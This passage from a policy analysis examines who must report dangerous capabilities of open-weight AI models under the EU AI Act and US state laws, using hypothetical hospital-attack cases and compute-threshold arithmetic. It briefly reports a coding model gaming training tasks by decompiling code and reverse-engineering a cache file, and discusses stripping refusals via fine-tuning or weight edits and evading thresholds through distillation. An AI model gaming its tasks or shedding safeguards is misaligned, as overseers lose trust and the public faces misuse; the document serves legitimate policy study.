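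A dispute in July 2026 gives some idea of how a host reacts to a warning, although it concerned sexual images, not weapons. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a test of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on Hugging Face, seven of which complied when asked to undress the person in a picture. Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) then wrote to the company, which already prohibited sexual content made without consent. According to her letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some tool developers' safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It had also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked how many tools it had removed and how a victim could notify it.

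A week later AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically identifies tools on the site that can produce such images, and argued that detection was therefore feasible. These tools run on the platform, so anyone can test them in a browser with a single prompt. It is much harder to recognise an uploaded model that gives expert help with a pathogen. The host would have to run the model, ask it dangerous questions and find a biologist to judge the answers, which it cannot realistically do for every upload.

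Hosts can act against an account or a file once someone warns them. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party summary of the company's rules, says they allow Hugging Face to suspend or terminate accounts. But a model removed by one host may reappear on another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when another platform, Civitai, banned models used to make sexual images of real people, its users organised to download them and upload them to Hugging Face.

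A duty to pass on warnings might suit hosts better than a broader duty to search for dangerous capabilities. A host would have to forward credible warnings about mass-harm capabilities to an authority and say whether it had removed the file. Without such a duty, a host could delete a dangerous model without telling the people who might need to prepare for it.

### Government evaluators

Governments can find dangerous capabilities themselves, and open weights make this easier because governments can test the model without the developer's cooperation. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service.

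One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 steps towards full control. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In a separate check of its safeguards on ten of these tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused.

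Z.ai itself had not published any results on cyber benchmarks. CAISI did not test copies of the model with the refusal training removed. That may matter little for these tasks, since the model was already willing to do them, but the result cannot show what further training on hacking would add. CAISI finished the work on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it on 17 July.

The timing was better for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The company offered the model as an online service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July, while the weights were still private. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's own report. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached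 it in 20 on average.

UK AISI and CAISI also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

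Both institutes published these results on public websites, where security teams, other governments and potential attackers could read them. The joint assessment does not mention a separate report to Moonshot or to a security agency, though the institutes may have made one. Publication is not automatic. AISI tested open-weight models internally through most of 2025 but did not publish its first analysis of how far they trail closed models until July 2026.

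Government testing also covers few models. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the open-weight model most capable at hacking. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but it means an obscure fine-tuned copy with an unusual ability is unlikely to be tested unless someone reports it.

### Complaints by firms that build on a model

Companies that build products on someone else's model are another likely source of warnings. Since July 2026 they have been able to complain formally to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. A downstream provider, meaning a company whose AI system uses a general-purpose model, can complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. The complainant must show that it is a downstream provider, give reasons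 and identify itself. The Commission treats complaints confidentially.

The channel is for breaches of the law, and a dangerous capability is not in itself a breach. If the model has systemic risk, the company could argue that the provider failed to assess or reduce that risk under Article 55. The provider of a smaller open-weight model has no such duty, so a company that discovers the model can break into corporate networks would have no breach to report. Hobbyists and academics cannot use the channel unless they provide an AI system built on the model.

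The European Commission directs people who want anonymity to its AI Act Whistleblower Tool. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer, and it also concerns possible violations. Neither route is meant for an independent researcher who has tested a lawful model.

### Should finders have a duty?

A duty to report dangerous capabilities once they are found gives people a reason not to look for them. A researcher who might be penalized for reporting late, or for misjudging what counts as dangerous, can avoid the risk by studying something else. Developers have the same incentive, but the law can counter it by requiring them to test their models, as Article 55 does for models with systemic risk, whereas it can hardly require every academic to test every model.

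Some finders would also have to incriminate themselves. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out that a person who gets nuclear secrets out of a model may have broken US secrecy laws, and that confirming a capability can be a crime if it means making a controlled substance. Supporters of disclosure propose a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Both Longpre and colleagues and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* call for one. This would address the fear of prosecution, but reporting would still take work, and it would still be hard to decide what to report. Many of the experts interviewed for the 2024 proposal thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which is a serious problem if people can be punished for not reporting.

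Reports may also spread the danger they describe. A central collection of them would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Longpre and colleagues accept this risk and reduce it by not storing reports centrally, though each recipient still has a copy. Having no private channel may be worse, since a researcher with nowhere to send a finding may post it on social media.

Reports on open-weight models need more care about what they include, because a dangerous fine-tuning recipe remains usable by anyone who obtains it. But defenders need to know roughly how cheap and easy the change was to judge how soon others will manage it. A first report could give the base model, the capability and the approximate cost, and leave the data and method for a secure conversation later. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would leave fine-tuning techniques out of reports altogether,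 but its reason is to protect companies' commercial secrets.

The last objection is that there would be too many reports. The same proposal estimates that a coordinator with 15 staff could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, most of them from five to ten leading companies, for about $8 million, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. A legal duty on everyone who finds something worrying in any open-weight model could produce far more, especially if people reported trivial results to be safe. Standard forms would help, as would using electronic signatures to give priority to known experts, as the proposal suggests. But neither would help much if the law made thousands of inexperienced people report under threat of a fine.

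These objections are strongest against a duty on individuals. They are weaker for government evaluators, who already have secure channels and legal authority, and for professional testing firms, which could report a few serious findings a year without much trouble. For students and independent researchers, a voluntary channel with a safe harbour would probably bring in more useful reports than a duty, as long as it accepted demonstrated capabilities and someone was required to read the reports.

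## Who would have to report in five concrete cases

Someone who merely finds a dangerous capability has no duty to report it under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models or the three state laws. So whether an authority receives a report depends on who trained the model, who altered it, and what has happened since.

The five hypothetical cases begin with the same discovery so that they can be compared. Testers show that a model can break into hospital networks without human guidance, before the model has hurt anyone. Criminals then set the model to attack a network that several hospitals share, and 60 patients die. With that many deaths, the state laws apply as well as the EU's AI Act. If two patients had died, only the AI Act would clearly cover the attack.

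In the cases below, "settled" means that the legal texts, including the Commission's non-binding guidelines, give a clear answer. "Arguable" means that a court could reasonably decide either way, and "absent" means that nobody has to report.

Before the attack, nobody has to file an incident report in any of the five cases, because a successful test is neither a serious incident nor a critical safety incident. The AI Office may still learn something from a provider's notice of its training compute or, if the provider signed the Code of Practice, from a corrected Model Report. The states require no similar disclosure when outsiders make a finding after release, unless a large developer promised it in its own framework.

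### Case 1: outsiders test the unaltered weights

Nobody has modified the model, so only the original developer can have a duty to report, and whether it does depends on training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10^24 FLOP) is below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the states' threshold of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) is above only the EU's. No open-weight model has a confirmed figure above both, so the third example is a hypothetical model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

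The hypothetical model's developer may have to tell the AI Office about a capability seen only in testing, but only if the developer signed the Code and the finding undermines its Model Report. Meta did not sign the Code, and the Code's safety chapter does not apply to gpt-oss-120b.

After the deaths, the hypothetical model's developer must report to the AI Office and to all three states. This duty is settled because the criminals used the developer's own weights. Meta would have to report only to the AI Office, starting in August 2027. OpenAI would not have to report to anyone, though California and Illinois would accept a voluntary report.

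The testers may notice before the developer does that the attack matches their finding. They could report it through California's public portal, but of the three models, only the hypothetical one is large enough for the attack to count as a critical safety incident.

### Case 2: a small team fine-tunes the model cheaply

Suppose the released model could not attack hospitals until a team fine-tuned it with 10^20 FLOP. The one-third threshold is about 16,000 times that amount for gpt-oss-120b and about 127,000 times that amount for Llama, so on compute alone the team is not a provider in the EU.

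The team could still be a provider under paragraph 62 of the guidelines, because its small change greatly increased what the model can do. For gpt-oss-120b, the team would still not have to report serious incidents, because it would be the provider of a model without systemic risk. For Llama, the team's model would inherit the original's systemic-risk status, so the team would have to report them.

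It is less clear whether the Llama team would have to notify the European Commission before anyone was hurt. In paragraph 71, the Commission requires any modifier that becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk to notify it. But the footnotes list only two triggers for notification, both compute thresholds that the team has not reached.

After the deaths, the team may have to report for Llama under EU law because it may count as a provider. From August 2027, Meta may also have to report because its weights indirectly led to the harm. Nobody has to report for gpt-oss-120b. If the team members are hobbyists who shared the copy non-commercially, they have no duty to report for either model.

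State law matters only if the team started from the imaginary model, because adding 10^20 operations to the compute of either other model leaves the total far below 10^26. The imaginary model's developer would then arguably have to report, since the incident may still "pertain" to its original model. The team would arguably have to report too if courts counted the original developer's compute towards the team's total, which is easier to argue in Illinois than in California or New York.

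### Case 3: Cursor retrains Kimi K2.5

Cursor, a US company that sells an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying which model it was built on. A user then found an identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the product. *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) reproduces the statements that followed. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, wrote that Composer 2 had an open-source base, which accounted for about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model. Moonshot confirmed through its Kimi account that the base was Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor used it through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks.

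Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens the behaviour behind the better attempts. Neither Cursor nor Moonshot published a training total in FLOP, but Moonshot has released enough detail for an estimate.

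Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for the earlier model and 32 billion active parameters. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot then trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, followed by 0.7 trillion tokens of mostly long documents and videos. Together that is 31.2 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.12 × 10^13) ≈ 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP

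This figure leaves out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, but it is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it is a quarter of Composer 2's total, that total is about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Cursor used 1.8 × 10^25 of it. The one-third threshold for Kimi K2.5 is 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so Cursor used about nine times that.

Robinson's figure is rough, and he did not say whether he was counting operations, processor time or money. By "the base", he may also have meant only the second round of training that turned Kimi K2 into K2.5, which took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor's share would then be 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, still more than four times the threshold, and the total including Kimi K2 would be about 1.5 × 10^25. He probably meant both rounds. According to the company blog Build Fast with AI, Cursor's chart for the next model, Composer 2.5, shows 7.5% of the compute going to Kimi K2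 and another 7.5% to K2.5.

The European Commission's counting method could also reduce Cursor's share. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, which may exclude the operations used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six, so if Cursor trained on everything the model wrote, the exclusion would remove about a quarter of the compute for that stage. Cursor would still be far above the threshold. Its use of low-precision arithmetic makes no difference, because the Commission counts every operation equally.

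Cursor's test results also suggest a significant change. On Cursor's internal programming benchmark, CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On the public Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. Cursor ran these tests itself. On a third benchmark, the improvement was much smaller when compared with Moonshot's own published score.

On these estimates, Cursor is the provider of the modified model in the EU, assuming it offers Composer 2 there. The total is above 10^25 FLOP, so the Act also presumes that Composer 2 has systemic risk. Cursor could argue that a coding model is not general-purpose, but the Commission treats code as a kind of text. Its examples of models that are too narrow include ones that only transcribe speech or play chess, while Composer 2 can also answer questions, write plans and search the web.

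Cursor might do better by arguing that Composer 2 is not among the most advanced models. But Cursor's own report makes that harder to argue, because it describes the model as competitive with the strongest ones, at least in programming. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9%). If Cursor contested the classification, it would still have to meet its duties while the Commission considered the argument.

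Suppose testers found that Composer 2 could break into hospital computer systems, though nobody has reported such a finding. Cursor would already have had to notify the Commission of the compute, but it would not have to file an incident report about the test. In a milder case that did happen, Composer 2.5 was being trained on tasks in which Cursor had deleted parts of a program. To solve them, the model reverse-engineered a leftover cache file in one case and decompiled Java code in another. Cursor discovered this with its monitoring tools and described it in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, though no incident-reporting rule required it to.

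After the deaths, Cursor would have to report to the AI Office. Moonshot would not, because Kimi K2.5's training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. No state would require a report from either company, because the combined compute is only about a quarter of the states' threshold.

Later models from Cursor come closer. Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to its own training, which implies a total of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It is also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. That would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for the state laws to apply, but the companies would have duties as original developers rather than as modifiers.

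### Case 4: a chain of modifiers, or a distilled model

Cursor made one large change on its own. If several companies had shared the work, it might be impossible to identify a provider. Suppose company A trains Kimi K2.5 further with 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the result, bringing the model's total training compute to 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Company B downloads that model, adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes a version that can attack hospitals. Together, A and B have added 73% of the compute Moonshot originally used, and the total is now 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25.

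A used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider. Whether B is a provider depends on which model counts as the original. If it is Kimi K2.5, B's threshold is 2.0 × 10^24 and B is a provider. If it is A's version, which B downloaded, the threshold is 2.6 × 10^24 and B is not a provider. The guidelines support both answers. B modified A's version, but the Commission may not regard that version as a separate original model because A's change was too small to make A a provider.

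If each modifier is compared with the version it downloaded, the limit grows by a third at every step. Starting from a model with compute B₀, n modifiers can bring the total close to

B₀ × (4/3)^n

without any of them using more than a third. A single modifier can take a model past 10^25 this way only from 7.5 × 10^24, but two can do it from 5.6 × 10^24, which includes Kimi K2.5, and three from 4.2 × 10^24, which includes gpt-oss-120b.

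B could instead become a provider because A didn't publish how much compute it used. If B can neither find out nor estimate that figure, its threshold may drop to the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22. Orrick advises modifiers to keep track of their changes in case these add up to a third. This helps a company that releases several versions of its own, but B may have no way to get A's figures.

A rule that added up everyone's compute would cover companies like A and B, but not a chain of hobbyists. Twenty people who each fine-tune Kimi K2.5 with 10^20 FLOP use 2 × 10^21 FLOP in total, about 0.03% of the original model's training compute. One might add knowledge of hospital equipment, another might remove the refusals, and a third might improve the model's use of hacking tools. The danger comes from combining these changes, and the last person may not know what the others did.

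After the deaths, B might have to report in the EU, because a court could treat crossing 10^25 as a significant change in systemic risk. Whether B had to notify the Commission before the attack depends on the same point. The hobbyists and Moonshot have no duty. State law does not apply at these totals. If the chain began with the imaginary model, the issues would be the same as in case 2, except that the original developer's connection to the harm would weaken with each change.

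Suppose a company distills Llama 3.1 405B by having it write 2 trillion tokens of answers and training a new 30-billion-parameter model on them. Under the Act, the company is the new model's provider, just as if it had built the model without Llama, and Meta is not. The new model contains none of Llama's weights, so the company has not modified Llama and the one-third rule does not apply.

Training the student also takes little compute: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The company does not have to count the compute Meta used to train Llama, but if it keeps the answers private, it must count the compute used to generate them, which is about 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12), or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is then 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold, so the company has no duty to report incidents.

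The compute used to generate answers that the company throws away also counts. If the company kept only one in six answers, the total would be just over 10^25, and the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act. But the European Commission does not require providers to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. By publishing the answers, the company could bring its total back down to 3.6 × 10^23 without changing the model.

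If Meta itself distilled Llama, the smaller version would count as the same model as Llama, so Meta would have systemic-risk duties for it. An outsider who made an identical version would not have those duties.

After the deaths, Meta would probably have no reporting duty for the outsider's student model, because the criminals never used Llama's weights. The state laws count only the student's own training, so nobody would have to report under them either.

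Many developers distil one model into another that already exists. If a company fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models on Llama's answers, the original model is Qwen, and the one-third threshold depends on Qwen's compute. Alibaba is then the original developer, even though the dangerous ability came from Llama.

### Case 5: the original developer is foreign or used too little compute

This case again uses Kimi K2.5, but without changes by Cursor or anyone else. Moonshot has since released larger or more capable models, but enough detail has been published about K2.5 to estimate its compute. The estimate is 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 60% of the EU threshold and 6% of the states' threshold.

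Moonshot has no duty to report incidents for K2.5 because it used too little compute to train the model. K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on about 31 trillion tokens. It would have needed about 52 trillion to reach the EU threshold and about 520 trillion to reach the states'. An American developer of the same model would have no duty either. Moonshot's location does not exempt it from the EU or state rules, though a state may find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States.

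Even Moonshot's basic EU duties may not apply yet. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, just before the rules took effect, which gives it until August 2027 to comply for that model. It could argue that K2.5 is a later version of K2 and has the same deadline. But training K2.5 on another 15 trillion tokens was arguably a new large training run, which would have begun a new lifecycle.

Moonshot has no duty to report, either before or after the deaths, unless the Commission designates K2.5 as a model with systemic risk. For a model below the compute threshold, the provider's duties start only when the Commission informs it of the designation. If the Commission designates K2.5 after the attack, Moonshot could therefore have to report future incidents, but not this one.

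Cases 3 and 5 together lead to an odd result. If Kimi K2.5 could already attack hospitals when Moonshot released it, Moonshot would have no duty to report an attack with its own model, but Cursor would have to report an attack with Composer 2.

### Who reports in each case

None of the three states requires anyone to report a capability that outsiders have only measured, so the table covers those states only for the period after the deaths. "Notice" means a notification of training compute, which does not have to mention the capability.

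| Case and model | EU, only measured | EU, after the deaths | California and New York, after the deaths | Illinois, after the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. gpt-oss-120b, unaltered | No one | No one | No one | No one |
| 1. Llama 3.1 405B, unaltered | No one | Meta, from August 2027 (settled) | No one | No one |
| 1. Imaginary model, unaltered | Developer, if it signed the Code (arguable) | Developer (settled) | Developer (settled) | Developer (settled) |
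| 2. gpt-oss-120b, cheap fine-tuning | No one | No one | No one | No one |
| 2. Llama 3.1 405B, cheap fine-tuning | Team, notice (arguable) | Team, or Meta from August 2027 (arguable) | No one | No one |
| 2. Imaginary model, cheap fine-tuning | Developer, if it signed the Code; team, notice (both arguable) | Developer or team (arguable) | Developer or team (arguable) | Developer or team (arguable; stronger case against the team) |
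| 3. Composer 2 | Cursor, notice (settled on these estimates) | Cursor (settled on these estimates) | No one | No one |
| 4. Kimi K2.5 after companies A and B | B, notice (arguable) | B (arguable) | No one | No one |
| 4. Student distilled from Llama | No one | No one | No one | No one |
| 5. Kimi K2.5, unaltered | No one | No one | No one | No one |

Nobody would have to report under any column in four rows: gpt-oss-120b with and without fine-tuning, the student model distilled from Llama, and unaltered Kimi K2.5. In the state columns, someone would have to report only in the two rows for the imaginary model, because all the other models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

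## Does training compute show when a modification is dangerous?

In case 2, a small team used 10^20 FLOP to turn gpt-oss-120b into a model that could attack hospitals, and nobody had to report the deaths that followed. Measured by compute alone, a modification that small does not count in the EU or in the three states. This is defensible only if the compute used for a modification is a fair guide to how much more dangerous the model becomes.

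### Why lawmakers measure compute

Researchers have found that a model's performance improves predictably as its developer uses more parameters, data and compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that these patterns, called scaling laws, are the scientific basis for compute thresholds. The paper calls thresholds simple but imprecise, and useful mainly for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

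Some such filter is necessary because no authority could test every model. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. A threshold well above 1% therefore excludes nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. Compute is also hard to dispute. Two engineers who know a model's parameter count and number of training tokens will calculate about the same figure, but they may disagree about what a test score means.

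Pistillo and Villalobos also calculate how much further training it takes to change a model's general ability. They start from the test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In the scaling law they use, the loss falls as compute rises:

new loss / old loss = (new compute / old compute)^(−0.15)

Random variation in the loss is about 1%, so the paper counts only a fall of at least 2% as a real improvement. Setting the ratio of new loss to old loss at 0.98 gives a compute ratio of 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144. A developer therefore needs 14.4% more compute to reach a 2% fall, which the paper rounds up to 15%. By the same formula, the EU's one-third threshold corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4%.

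This calculation partly supports the one-third threshold, because a modifier who crosses it with ordinary training data has probably made the model detectably better. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it may hardly change when a modifier trains a model intensively on one branch of virology, even though the model has gained knowledge that an authority would want to hear about.

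### Exposing an ability the model already has

Some modifications expose an ability already in the weights, most often by undoing the training that made the model refuse, while others add a new ability. The two kinds can look the same to a user, who sees only that the model now helps with something it did not before, but they require very different amounts of training.

Exposing an ability takes little compute. Williams and colleagues cite research from 2023 that established this, including Qi and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) starts from the observation that models still often refuse far fewer harmful requests after someone fine-tunes them for a specialist field. The paper proposes to repair such a model without training,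 by copying the part of the original weights that produces refusals. The method builds on earlier work that weakened refusals by editing the weights. Someone who removes a model's refusals by editing its weights uses no training compute, so no training compute threshold, however low, would cover the change.

Developers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews these attempts and reports that several hundred training steps were consistently enough to undo existing techniques. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights, made after it processes a batch of text. In the paper's own experiments, a step covered about 33,000 tokens and the original training covered 550 billion, so 300 steps would take about 0.002% of the original compute. The team in case 2 used about the same share. Other experiments used different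 models and batch sizes, so this is only an indication of scale.

People can also expose an ability by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took a model with some knowledge relevant to biological threats and applied circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles the model's internal processing when such topics come up. The safeguard quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological threats. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could bring back a dangerous ability in the same way and have no reason to test for it.

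The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. It also warns that these actors may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. An ability exposed in an open-weight model may therefore matter to companies that have never released weights.

The distinction also affects who could make a useful report. The original developer could have found an exposed ability by testing a version of its model without refusals, because the ability was already there, but it could not have found one that the modifier added.

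### Adding an ability that was absent

*Deep Ignorance* is the most direct test of how hard it is to add dangerous knowledge to a model. O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and at AISI, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents that might teach a model about biological threats.

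Their filter had two stages. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents, and a small language model classified the rest. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the search flagged, which removed about 8% of the main training text. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

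The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Many of the questions can be guessed from the options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. The researchers therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other language models could not answer from the options alone. They also wrote a second test of 1,076 questions, in which the model judged each answer separately without seeing the alternatives. On that harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

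The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. This took roughly 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models showed "substantial resistance" throughout, lasting more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on them.

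Since the attack trained the same model, the number of parameters cancels, and its share of the original compute is

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

The attack used 0.055% of the original compute, about one six-hundredth of the EU's threshold. It did not fully succeed, so restoring the knowledge takes more compute than that, and nobody yet knows how much more. Even a hundred times as much would be only 5.5% of the original compute, which is still below the threshold.

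A person who teaches a model one dangerous subject will also probably run out of specialist text long before reaching one third of the original training compute and becoming a provider on that criterion. For these models, a third of the original training is about 183 billion tokens. The attack trained twice on a collection of about 150 million tokens, which a modifier would have to repeat some 1,200 times to reach one third.

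The experiment is a limited guide to today's models. Total training compute was 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11), or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The questions tested factual knowledge, but an attacker would also need practical skill. A larger model might learn the missing subject faster because it knows more of the related biology, or it might work out the answers itself.

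Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a test with the abstracts. The researchers point out that a person who can look up the text may gain little from having a model read it. The model could help more by explaining a difficult text.

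### The results beside one third

The table compares these results with the EU's threshold. The middle two rows come from older work that Pistillo and Villalobos collected. In one, a small amount of extra training with a method called UL2R greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks. In the other, developers fine-tuned three families of models, two to follow instructions (Flan and Bloomz) and one to do mathematics (Minerva).

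| Modification | Effect | Share of original compute | Relative to one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps against an ordinary safeguard, at the scale of *Deep Ignorance* | Exposes an ability | About 0.002% | About 1/19,000 |
| Longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* | Did not fully restore the knowledge | 0.055% | 1/600 |
| UL2R | Much better on practical tasks | 0.1% to 1% | 1/330 to 1/33 |
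| Flan, Bloomz and Minerva | Better at following instructions or at mathematics | Less than 10% | Less than 1/3 |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | Much better at programming | About 300% | About 9 times |

Only Composer 2 is above the threshold. The Flan and Bloomz results probably reflect mostly abilities the models already had, since Pistillo and Villalobos describe this kind of training as a way to elicit existing abilities. Minerva's training comes closer to adding an ability, because its developers used a large body of mathematics.

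A lower threshold would change little. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one run or several. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 7,000 times what the team in case 2 used. A threshold low enough to cover that team would also cover most of the 80,000 modified Llamas.

### Evidence in favour of compute

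Small amounts of fine-tuning often add little to what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos call it generally accepted that fine-tuning mostly adjusts the general abilities a model already has. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning usually produces a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Pistillo and Villalobos quote their paper, as do O'Brien and colleagues. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) also stresses that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them.

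This supports a compute threshold for abilities that a modification adds, but weakens the case for one when the modification exposes abilities the model already had. If fine-tuning hides dangerous knowledge without removing it, a little further training can bring it back, as Jain and colleagues also found. An attack on a hospital does the same harm whether the ability behind it was added or was in the weights from the start.

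A model can also score higher on a test without knowing more about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the real subject harder to learn. The filtered models often scored better afterwards, though the documents were unlikely to have taught them correct facts. The researchers suspect that the models had learned enough of the vocabulary to guess well. Some reports that fine-tuning with little compute made a model dangerous may have a similar explanation.

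Modifications that use a lot of compute do seem to change models in important ways. The one-third threshold correctly classifies Composer 2, which is much better at programming than Kimi K2.5, as a substantially different model.

More modifiers may cross the threshold, as Cursor did, because developers can now spend heavily on reinforcement learning after the original training. Cursor's share of the compute rose from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5, but that share includes further training on code as well as reinforcement learning, and Cursor gave no separate figures. One company is also weak evidence of a trend. The Commission may exclude the compute that a model uses to generate its practice attempts, so a modifier's official share could grow more slowly than its spending.

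Compute is therefore better at identifying large changes than at ruling out dangerous small ones. It can also produce false alarms. A company that trains a model on a third more text to improve its Finnish would become a provider even if the model's dangerous abilities had not changed.

### Ways around the thresholds

So far the modifiers have not been trying to stay below a threshold, but some will have a reason to. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. They expect some firms to follow the Act's wording while defeating its purpose. Chrysler did this with US environmental rules in 2001, when it designed a small car whose wheel spacing made it a "light truck". They acknowledge there is little documented evidence of AI companies avoiding the AI Act this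 way yet.

Pistillo and Villalobos analyse four techniques that let a developer get more capability from less training compute. They wrote about the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047. The order is no longer in force and SB 1047 never took effect, but the state laws that followed also rely on training compute.

A developer could avoid a compute threshold by training a model to just below it and then improving the model with a separate fine-tuning run. The executive order did not specify whether the second run counted. The AI Act and SB 53 both count a developer's later fine-tuning of its own model, which largely closes this loophole within one company. The loophole remains when different companies do the runs, as with companies A and B in case 4.

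Distillation is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that by training a new model to learn from an existing one, a developer can match the existing model's abilities with as little as 10% of the compute. The estimate is rough, and some of their examples compare the sizes of the two models rather than the compute needed for equal performance. In the one experiment they plot, the best distilled models needed 40% of the compute that ordinary ones did.

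They suggest that regulators either divide the threshold by ten for distilled models, which would make it 10^24 FLOP in the EU, or apply the rules to any model whose teacher was above the normal threshold. In case 4, a company distilled a student model from Llama 3.1 405B. If the company keeps Llama's answers private, its total is 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP and either remedy would cover the student. If it publishes them, the total falls to 3.6 × 10^23 and only the second remedy would. Hacker and Holweg favour something similar to the second remedy: a presumption that a model distilled from one above the threshold has the same capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Both the second remedy and this presumption depend on knowing which model was the teacher, which is often disputed.

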